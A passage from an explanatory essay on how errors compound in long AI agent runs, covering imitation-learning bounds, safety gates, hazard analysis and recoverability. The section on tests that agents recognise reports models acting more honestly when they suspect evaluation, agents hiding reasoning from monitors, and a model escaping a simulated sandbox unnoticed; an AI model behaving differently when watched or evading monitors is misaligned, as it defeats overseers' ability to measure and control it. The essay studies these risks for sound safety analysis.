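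In the first row, the rate comes from ordinary runs, and the quadratic bound applies. In the second, the company has labelled runs that the gated assistant produced, including what happened after its mistakes, so there is no distribution shift to allow for. The average number of deviations is then T times the rate. If the cost that one deviation can add is limited, their total cost grows in proportion to T.

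The third row uses D, the share of runs with any deviation. A company can estimate it by replaying recorded runs and checking whether any of the assistant's deviations would have passed the gate. If none does in 299 independent runs, D is below 1% with 95% confidence, for runs of that length. As with conformal calibration, judging whole runs removes a factor of T. But over 500 steps, an office assistant will hardly ever do everything in the bookkeeper's order. If harmless differences count as deviations, D will be close to 1 and the bound will be useless. To leave them out, the company has to be sure that they stay harmless for the rest of the run.

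The second row is the most informative for a real assistant, but it also takes the most work to keep up to date. The runs have to come from the agent with the gate switched on, and a new model or threshold changes the states again, so the old rate no longer applies.

Real gates also fall short of the idealised one. They check for violations and let most other deviations through, and they usually return control to the agent after a block, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode's 17% miss rate therefore cannot serve as ε in T²ε.

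### Whether the check weakens too

The 0.001 above depends on the gate missing a tenth of deviations wherever they occur. After a slip, however, the gate has to judge a situation that its tests may not have covered, so it may miss more deviations just when the agent makes more of them. Suppose that in such situations the agent deviates at 20% of steps instead of 1%, and the gate misses half of the deviations instead of a tenth. The two increases multiply, so the rate of undetected deviations rises from 0.1% to 10%.

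There is good evidence that a check's accuracy depends on the kind of violation. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the violations in a hand-picked set and 46% of the planted instructions in the AgentDojo benchmark, with nearly the same false-block rate on each (9% and 10%). Ray attributes the difference to Meta having built the classifier around categories of harmful content, which only partly match the ways an agent can break its rules.

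*AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces a guard model for agents, found something similar on three benchmarks of complete agent runs. General-purpose models did much better than existing guard models. Some guards caught very few of the unsafe runs, and Google's ShieldGemma caught fewer than 10%. Many of these guards were trained on single prompts or short conversations, and *AgentDoG* gives the unfamiliar format as a likely contributor to their poor results. This evidence doesn't show that format was the only cause, because the guards also differ from the general-purpose models in size and capabilities.

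Length is a separate matter, because a long history can be ordinary. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, generated so that the surrounding turns carried no hint of the right verdict. Monitors that saw one session at a time scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because the design left nothing in a single session to tell the two classes apart. When the monitors had a pair of sessions and a rule to apply, their average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no single monitor's accuracy followed that average trend. Two of the seven were almost perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

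Auto mode's classifier did not show this weakness in Anthropic's test with inserted commands. The two results suggest that only some checks stay reliable as runs get longer, and that a developer has to test each check on long runs to find out whether it does.

A check can also help most in unfamiliar situations. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) added a rule-based guard to a learned driving policy. The guard lowered the success rate by 1.0 point in familiar scenes but improved it by 15% in unfamiliar ones, where the benchmark's other main score rose by only 0.6%. Without the guard, the policy accelerated towards an unfamiliar object and drove into a painted wall as if it were open road. The guard helped because it did not depend on the learned policy's interpretation of the scene.

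The same reasoning favours simple checks for the office assistant. A gate that compares each payee with an approved list works as well at step 400 of a confused run as at step 1, because its only inputs are the payee and the list. It catches only one kind of violation, but its miss rate for that kind should be the same in use as in tests. A language model that reads the whole history can catch far more, but because the history affects its judgments, its miss rate in tests is a less reliable guide to its miss rate in use.

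None of these tests compares a gate's miss rate before and after the agent's own first mistake. Each instead varies the kind of violation, the length of the session or the familiarity of the scene. These are reasonable substitutes, but they don't show how large the effect is in a real run that has gone wrong.

### A guarantee that does not weaken with length

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) dispute the usual conclusion drawn from the quadratic bound, that learning from recorded runs alone must go badly over long horizons. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of expert runs gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on T.

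The older argument combines two bounds. For the first, let Π be the set of policies training can choose from, and n the number of expert runs it learns from. If Π contains the expert, training reduces the deviation rate per step to about log|Π|/n. Longer runs contain more examples but don't lower this guaranteed rate, because the steps within a run depend on each other. The second bound, proved above, is that if the total cost of a run is at most R, a deviation rate of ε adds at most RTε. Neither bound can be improved in general, which suggested that their combination couldn't be either.

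Foster and colleagues bound the chance of error over a whole run instead of the rate per step. They analyse behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Developers ordinarily train language models to predict text with the same loss. Because the probabilities of successive actions multiply, the losses over a run add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Minimising the loss therefore fits whole runs, and each run counts as one example, however long it is. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, this limits D, the chance of any deviation in the run, to about log|Π|/n. The extra cost is then at most about R log|Π|/n, which depends on T only through R. If every step can cost 1, R equals T, and the bound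 grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The difference is large at realistic scales. Suppose there are a million candidate policies and 1,000 recorded runs of 500 steps each. Ignoring constant factors, log|Π|/n is then about 1.4%. In the older argument, this is a rate per step, so it is multiplied by 500, giving a useless bound of 6.9 on the probability of failure. In Foster and colleagues' argument, it is a rate per run, so the learner fails at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the expert.

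Both results can be true because they start from different information. Ross and Bagnell take ε as given, and D can then lie anywhere between ε and Tε. Their worst case is a learner with D equal to Tε, and such learners exist. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss on enough runs will not produce a learner with a large D. In the ditch example, a D of 1.4% over 100 steps means an ε of only 0.00014, and the quadratic bound and the new one both give an extra cost of 1.4. A company that knows only a deviation rate per step must still rely on the quadratic bound.

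Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by training imitators for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider on tasks of varying length. With the reward scaled to the same total, the imitator's shortfall did not depend on length for the robot and shrank slightly with length in the game. The shortfall was also largely independent of length in simplified text-generation experiments, although Foster and colleagues describe those results as more nuanced.

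For an agent to avoid the factor of T, its policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. If training fits a separate policy for each step, the factor returns. When the expert's choices vary at random and every step can incur a penalty, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, even with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues get linear growth in that case only by also assuming, roughly, that the expert can recover from a bad action.

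The hardest condition to meet is that Π contains the expert. A bookkeeper may remember a phone call that left no trace in the mailbox, and a policy that reads only the mailbox cannot reproduce what the bookkeeper does with that memory. Foster and colleagues extend their results to policy classes that only approximate the expert, but they leave a thorough study of that case to others. Their guarantee also covers only agents that learned by imitating expert runs, not those that got their policies in some other way, such as by trial and error. They expect that the instabilities practitioners report are real and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

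### Small errors in continuous actions

For robots, the worst case is worse than quadratic. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems in which an action is a list of real numbers, such as forces or steering angles. A learner will almost never match an expert's steering angle exactly, so its deviation rate, counted as before, is close to 100%, and neither the quadratic bound nor Foster and colleagues' guarantee is informative. Error has to be measured instead as the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and small distances can grow over the run.

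Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, any smooth, predictable imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger, as a function of the number of steps T, than its error on the expert's data. This is true even though the expert and the system in these tasks are also smooth and predictable, and the system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. As an illustration of exponential growth, an error that grows by 10% a step increases about 14,000-fold in 100 steps and 190 million-fold in 200, while T² goes from 10,000 to 40,000.

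The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the recorded runs which system is the real one. Both systems are stable without any input, so doing nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any imitation the learner chooses destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, zero input and even random input led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

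The theorem does not cover imitators that are not smooth, that use more than the current state, or whose randomness depends strongly on the state. It also does not apply if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. But if the system is unstable without the expert's control, exponential growth in error is unavoidable for any method that learns only from unmodified expert runs.

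*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) analyses two remedies that roboticists already use. Two of the three people behind the negative result also worked on this paper. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the new states in between. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents exponential error growth if the system is stable by itself. The policy doesn't react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system's stability has time to damp them. For systems that are not stable by themselves, they proved that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough. The expert then has to correct many small disturbances, and the learner sees how. Unlike DAgger, a well-known training method, this doesn't require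 the expert to label states that the learner reached.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tested whether this is why chunking works in practice. The experiments used robot policies with a short memory, trained on four simulated tasks with two kinds of expert for each: one that acted only on what the robot could see at the moment, and one that also relied on the past. With the first kind, policies that looked again after every action generally did best. Longer chunks helped mainly with the second kind, where they made up for the robot's short memory. On a furniture assembly task, a direct attempt to reduce compounding errors changed the best chunk length much less than changing the expert did. Chunking brought no further benefit once the policies had a long enough memory.

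These results conflict with one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which longer chunks helped a robot assemble a frame and hang a tool on it even though the expert used no memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests two reasons. The learner had little training data, which would have made compounding errors larger than usual. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and selecting its successful runs could have made it look as if it used memory. Compounding errors thus seem real, but with a few hundred demonstrations they seem to matter less than the theory alone would suggest.

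The exponential result does not carry over directly to the office assistant, because its actions are text and therefore discrete, but it does matter for gates on machines with continuous controls. Such a gate can't require an exact match with the expert, so it needs a tolerance. Deviations within the tolerance always pass, and in an unfavourable system a series of them is enough to take the machine far off course. By the time one exceeds the tolerance, the machine may already be in a state that is hard to recover from.

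### Tests that the agent recognises

Measuring step error on the agent's own runs removes the shift only if those runs resemble the ones in actual use. Test runs may contain signs that they are tests, and the model may notice them. A state includes everything the model has read so far, so any such sign makes the state different from those in actual use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the team expected. According to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of rounds in one test,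 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose a tester finds deviations at 0.1% of steps, and the model suspects a test in 96% of rounds, all equally long. If it deviated only in the other 4%, its rate in those rounds would be 2.5%. A model that never suspects a test in ordinary use might then deviate 25 times as often as the tester found. This is the worst case, because the model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it, may also consider it in ordinary use, and may act the same way regardless.

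Some evidence suggests that an error rate measured in one situation doesn't always hold in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task. Still, a tester who used only the prompt with the extra line would have understated Fable 5.2's rate without it by a factor of about five.

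*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity to connect its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct a measured error rate for the effect.

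A monitor can also change an agent's behaviour if the agent knows about it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning when they learn they are being monitored. A check that depends on reading this reasoning would then do worse in use than in a test where the agent did not know about the check.

Replacing the agent can invalidate a measured miss rate, just as changing the situation can. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated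 actions. Still, a company that had measured its gate's miss rate with last year's agent would have to measure it again for this one, even if the gate and the tasks hadn't changed.

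## Whether errors compound in current agents

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, in which the agent never recovers from a slip. To find out how risk changes over the runs of real agents, researchers borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, the chance of failing at the next moment given survival so far. If hₜ is the hazard at step t, the chance of getting through all T steps is

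(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_T).

If early errors make later failure more likely, the hazard rises during the run. A falling hazard would mean that a run that has started well will probably succeed.

### What a constant hazard implies

If the risk of failure is the same at every step, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed number of steps, called the agent's *half-life*. The office assistant with a 0.1% risk per step has a half-life of 693 steps. This is also its *50% horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest task an agent can complete with a success rate of at least p is ln p / ln 0.5 times its half-life.

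| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 693 steps |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 223 steps |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 105 steps |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 steps |

If the chance of failure is the same at every step, a good start is no evidence about the rest of the run. An assistant that reaches step 600 without failing is exactly as likely to get through another 693 steps as it was at step 1.

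### The dispute over METR's curves

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, publishes the best-known data on success and task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR built its newer set of 228 tasks, most of them software work. Several engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all, and METR took the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. The analyses use only whether each AI run succeeded, so they do not show at which step a run failed.

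Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fits the earlier version of these data about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first, whereas a constant hazard predicts a third, but Ord considered the difference within the noise. People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours, where a constant hazard predicts about 6%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, but also that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve. He added in a footnote that pooling tasks of different difficulty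 could affect AI agents' curves in the same way.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance of surviving a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but their k had hardly changed.

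The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability a company would want. If k is 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute, rather than nearly nine minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concluded that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

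### Two kinds of task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like these cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. To see why, suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. These chances never change during a task.

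| Task length | Success, easy | Success, hard | Success, all tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |

The apparent hazard falls from 50% to 11%, although each task's hazard is constant. Hard tasks cause most of the failures in the first hour, and almost no runs on hard tasks remain by the third. A single kind of task whose hazard really fell from 50% to 18% to 11% would produce the same overall success rates.

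In Zhao's general model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the run. A fitted k of 0.6 then shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53.

Running the same task twice helps distinguish the explanations. In the mixed case, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 41% of the time, the average of 81% for easy tasks and 1% for hard ones. With a single kind of task and independent runs, both succeed 25% of the time.

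This comparison also shows whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising. Under a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once, which is why 41% appears again in the table at two hours. In Zhao's model, a task of difficulty Z succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Squaring this doubles the exponent, and so does making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. The test is therefore to find the length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs both do at the original length. If that length is twice the original, the hazard is constant. A greater length indicates a falling hazard and a smaller one a rising hazard. With the single kind of task above, one run's success rate would not drop to 25% until between six and seven hours, if the curve continued as in the mixed case, so the method would correctly detect a falling hazard.

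### What METR's repeated runs show

Repeated runs of the same task end the same way unusually often. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result on every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The tasks thus seem to differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given model, beyond what their length would predict.

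Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases. In the main analyses of both, no model had a 95% interval entirely on the falling side. For the five strongest models in the older release, every interval lay entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. For GPT-5, two runs of the same task both succeeded about as often as one run succeeded on tasks 1.2 times as long. The newer release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches for that comparison, and three of those had intervals entirely on the rising side. When Zhao excluded tasks whose times METR had estimated rather than measured with people, none of the ten had an interval entirely on the rising side.

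These results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and hard tasks must be equally common at every length. The overall success curve must have the shape METR assumes, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on the results. A server fault that affects a whole batch would make runs agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem, but it does not remove the effect of causes that persist across batches.

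The result implies a hazard that rises within a task only if we also assume that a ten-minute task resembles the first ten minutes of an hour-long one. That is plausible for the office assistant, because processing 500 invoices is much like processing 50 invoices ten times, but a two-day software project isn't a series of one-hour projects. If long tasks are disproportionately difficult for agents, the data would look the same even if errors didn't compound. Zhao's reanalysis therefore removes the support for a falling hazard without establishing a rising one. The newest models it covers, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, also have successors by now.

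Recording the step at which each run fails does not by itself solve the problem of mixed difficulty. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested whether eight older models would wait through 20 steps for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one at once. The agents gave in at the first decision in 6.2% of 84,540 runs and at some point in 17.6%, so more than a third of the failures came at the first decision. These totals combine eight models and 64 sets of conditions, and some models were much more prone to early failure than others, which complicates reading the pattern as the steeply falling hazard it appears to be.

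### Models that see their own errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly studied errors within a run. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns.

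Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. The cause could have been either the growing length of the history or the errors in it. To tell these apart, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

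Larger models did better at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more errors.

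Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, hiding the older turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't need those turns.

Self-conditioning and a rising hazard can both be called compounding, but they are different effects. Self-conditioning cannot make an agent's first mistake more likely, because until then the agent's history contains none of its own mistakes. If any mistake fails the run, self-conditioning therefore doesn't change the run's risk of failure. It matters when a run can survive small mistakes and each one makes a serious mistake more likely.

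### Newer tests

The models in that experiment are now old, and later tests suggest that reasoning only partly protects models from earlier errors. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed eleven reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check these attempts and then asked for a new solution. Most open models lost between 10 and 20 points on competition mathematics. On one set of problems, Qwen3-32B dropped from 65% to 41% after a single failed attempt, although earlier errors had not affected the reasoning models of its family in the running-sum task. A likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues made the models study the mistakes, while the earlier models could ignore them. GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of the four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about four. Telling models that the attempt was wrong did not generally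 restore their accuracy.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that a model's accuracy in conversations without errors correlates only weakly with its accuracy after errors. High accuracy on error-free tests is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave after a mistake, which is another instance of distribution shift.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard of separate skills over 400 steps. A small model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, processed one record per step. It had to keep a count, add two numbers and recognise codes that had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the record stayed near 0.4% per step. For recognising repeated codes, the hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from the test design, because codes that repeated after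 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in the run. The model did not miss more of the codes that repeated after a short gap. But it did mistake new codes for old ones more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

Serval then added 10 to the model's count once, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When the correct count appeared before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The uncorrected mistake caused no new counting mistakes, but it made every later count wrong. The assistant's note about the March invoices could make later steps wrong in the same way.

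Errors also cluster in real agents' runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human-checked labels for every step of runs in software engineering and computer use.

| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

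Some of this jump probably reflects differences between tasks, since every step is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. Even taken at face value, these rates do not imply quadratic growth. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a streak of errors would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The share of wrong steps would level off at about 5% and 11%, respectively, and their total number would grow in proportion to T. The ditch in the earlier example was worse because there was no way out of it. However, a correct step does not mean the agent has repaired the earlier mistake. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

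There is also evidence that some mistakes help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors and 76.0% of later errors of the same type, perhaps because their history then contained a correction as well as a mistake. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that errors need not compound. A model worked through the checksum algorithm MD5 in 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones.

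Most experiments on self-conditioning had no outside world that a mistake could change. According to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), they therefore do not separate errors in the record from errors in the world. The distinction matters if the proposed remedy is to delete mistakes from the history. If the office assistant has already paid the March suppliers twice, deleting the payments from its history does not bring the money back, and it removes the information the assistant would need to notice the problem.

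### Where to put the checks

If the hazard rises, the company should check more closely late in a run or use shorter runs. If the hazard falls, it should put the checks at the start. If the tasks differ in difficulty, it should sort them before they begin. A company that mistakes this last case for a falling hazard might relax its checks too soon. In the example with two kinds of task, the success curve might lead it to do so after the first hour. Only a tenth of the surviving runs are then on hard tasks, but they produce half of the failures in the second hour. Turning hard tasks away would cut the failure rate in the first hour from 50% to 10%.

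Wang and colleagues found early faults in failed runs, but this is not enough to show whether the hazard falls. A fault can lengthen its own run, as the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner did, and so look earlier than it was. The early faults are still a reason to check early, because late errors are often consequences of earlier ones. A language model used by Rahman and colleagues classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh faults, but only 39% of those in the last third. A late check may therefore stop a harmful action without catching its cause.

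A company can also run checks after particular events instead of on a fixed schedule. Under the simple model above, the steps directly after a wrong step are about 5% of all steps in software engineering but contain 40% of the wrong ones. In computer use, they are 11% of steps and contain 58% of the wrong ones. But wrong steps are hard to identify. The best of six frontier models that Rahman and colleagues tested located the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. For now, a company could check more closely after errors that the software reports, such as a rejected command or a failed test.

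A check that adds text to the agent's history may itself cause errors. When Serval repeated the rules before every step, the model misrecognised a code within 25 steps in all eight runs. Adding irrelevant text before each step caused counting errors in all 20 runs. These results come from one small model, but they are a reason to test reminders before relying on them.

A company can measure the pattern for its own agent by running the same jobs several times at several lengths, for example with the first 50, 100 and 200 invoices of each test mailbox. If the same few jobs keep failing, sorting will help most. If success on each job falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, the late steps need more attention. The tests should also include full-length runs, because the error rate can rise late in a run. At the error rate Serval's model had before step 200, 68% of runs with no recognition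 error so far would get through the next 200 steps without one, compared with only 11% at its rate after step 200.

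## What one mistake costs

The quadratic bound T²ε assumes that the first mistake ruins the rest of the run. Most mistakes do less damage, because an expert who took over at the next step could correct them. *Recoverability*, written u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the run's total loss when the expert takes over in this way.

To define it exactly, let Q*(s, a) be the *cost-to-go* of action a in state s. This is the total cost expected from that step to the end of the run if the system takes action a now and the expert takes every later action. The expert's own choice in that state is π*(s). Then u is the smallest number for which

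Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state that the system can reach. Despite the name, a high u is bad. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) interprets a closely related constant as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. That reading fits when every step before the recovery costs 1.

For actions that can be wrong by degrees, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) limits the extra cost to μ times a measure of the action's distance from the expert's. If the expert would pay €300, paying €310 counts as a smaller deviation than paying €3,000. This bound also suits robots with continuous actions.

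Recoverability describes what the expert could repair, which may be much more than the agent can. An agent that fails to notice its mistake keeps deviating, and those further deviations count toward ε in the theory.

### Undoing an action and recovering from it

An action is reversible if some later action can restore the earlier state. Suppose the office assistant moves 20,000 sorted emails into a single folder. The bookkeeper could move them all back, but it would take a week, so the action is reversible but u is large. Sending an email with a spelling mistake is irreversible but does almost no harm.

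*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some can be reversed exactly, usually at low cost. Others can only be compensated for, at a cost, as with a refund. The rest can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Once an agent has acted, a better model or prompt cannot remove the unavoidable cost of undoing the action. Developers can lower that cost beforehand by changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to compensate or by postponing irreversible steps. A bank interface that held each payment for an hour would lower u even if the assistant did not improve.

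*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare for recovery in this way. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS saves checkpoints and keeps a stack of executed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that an agent may be allowed to use a tool even if a mistake with it cannot be undone. In its experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state, what had changed since and which recovery method was used. Restoring yesterday's copy of a ledger, for example, removes a wrong entry but also removes today's correct ones. Delaying recovery can therefore increase the loss, whereas u is defined for an expert who takes over at once. Even if the expert does so, an early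 irreversible action can limit every later correction. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore counts everything that follows an action as part of its cost, as the cost-to-go does.

### Replacing the agent one step at a time

Ross and colleagues used u to prove a bound that grows in proportion to T. It requires ε to be the deviation rate on the system's own runs. The proof starts with a run in which the agent takes every action, then gives the last step to the expert, then the last two, and so on. For a run of three steps, there are four cases:

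| Average cost | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₃ = J(π) | agent | agent | agent |
| J₂ | agent | agent | expert |
| J₁ | agent | expert | expert |
| J₀ = J(π*) | expert | expert | expert |

1. Let Jₜ be the average cost when the agent takes the first t actions and the expert takes the rest. The agent's extra cost, J(π) − J(π*), equals (J_T − J_{T−1}) + … + (J₁ − J₀), because all the terms in between cancel.
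2. In Jₜ and Jₜ₋₁ alike, the agent takes the first t − 1 actions, so both cases reach step t in the same states with the same probabilities. These are states from the agent's own runs. At step t the agent acts in one case and the expert in the other, and the expert takes all later actions in both. The difference is therefore the average of Q*(s, agent's action) − Q*(s, expert's action).
3. This difference is zero when the two choose the same action and at most u when they don't. If the agent deviates at step t with probability εₜ, then Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ is at most uεₜ.
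4. The average of ε₁, …, ε_T is ε, so their sum is Tε, and

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The first two steps of the proof are exact. The extra cost of a run equals the sum of how much each of the agent's actions raises the expert's cost-to-go. This equation is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) traces to Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002). The bound becomes loose only at step 3 of the proof, which assumes that every deviation raises the cost-to-go by the largest possible amount.

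With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, an agent deviates 0.1 times per run on average. If u is 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1. For example, u is 1 when the only cost is disagreement with the expert, because an expert who takes over never disagrees with itself. If u is 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5. For example, u could be 5 if a mistake adds a cost of 1 immediately and that added cost shrinks by 20% at every step under the expert's control, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … stays below 5 however long the run is.

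If u is 100, the limit is 10, the same as T²ε, and the earlier ditch example reaches it. A learner that falls in at the first step of one run in ten, and then does whatever the expert would do there, has a deviation rate of 0.001 on its own runs but an average extra cost of 10. Measuring ε on the states the learner visits therefore doesn't improve the bound when nobody can repair the mistake.

For run-level failure, the total cost is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so u is the most that one wrong action can raise the probability of failure if the expert takes over immediately. With 500 steps and an ε of 0.001, a u of 1 adds at most 50 percentage points to the expert's own failure rate, and a u of 0.02 adds at most 1 point. u depends on how the company defines failure. If any payment to an account outside the approved list counts as failure, such a payment has a u of 1 even if the bank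 returns all the money.

The proof needs the limit u only for actions that the system takes. A gate can therefore reduce ε by stopping deviations, or reduce u by stopping the most harmful ones. For example, holding all payments above €1,000 for approval hardly changes the deviation rate if most deviations are clumsy drafts, but it limits the damage from one wrong payment.

### Five mistakes in the office

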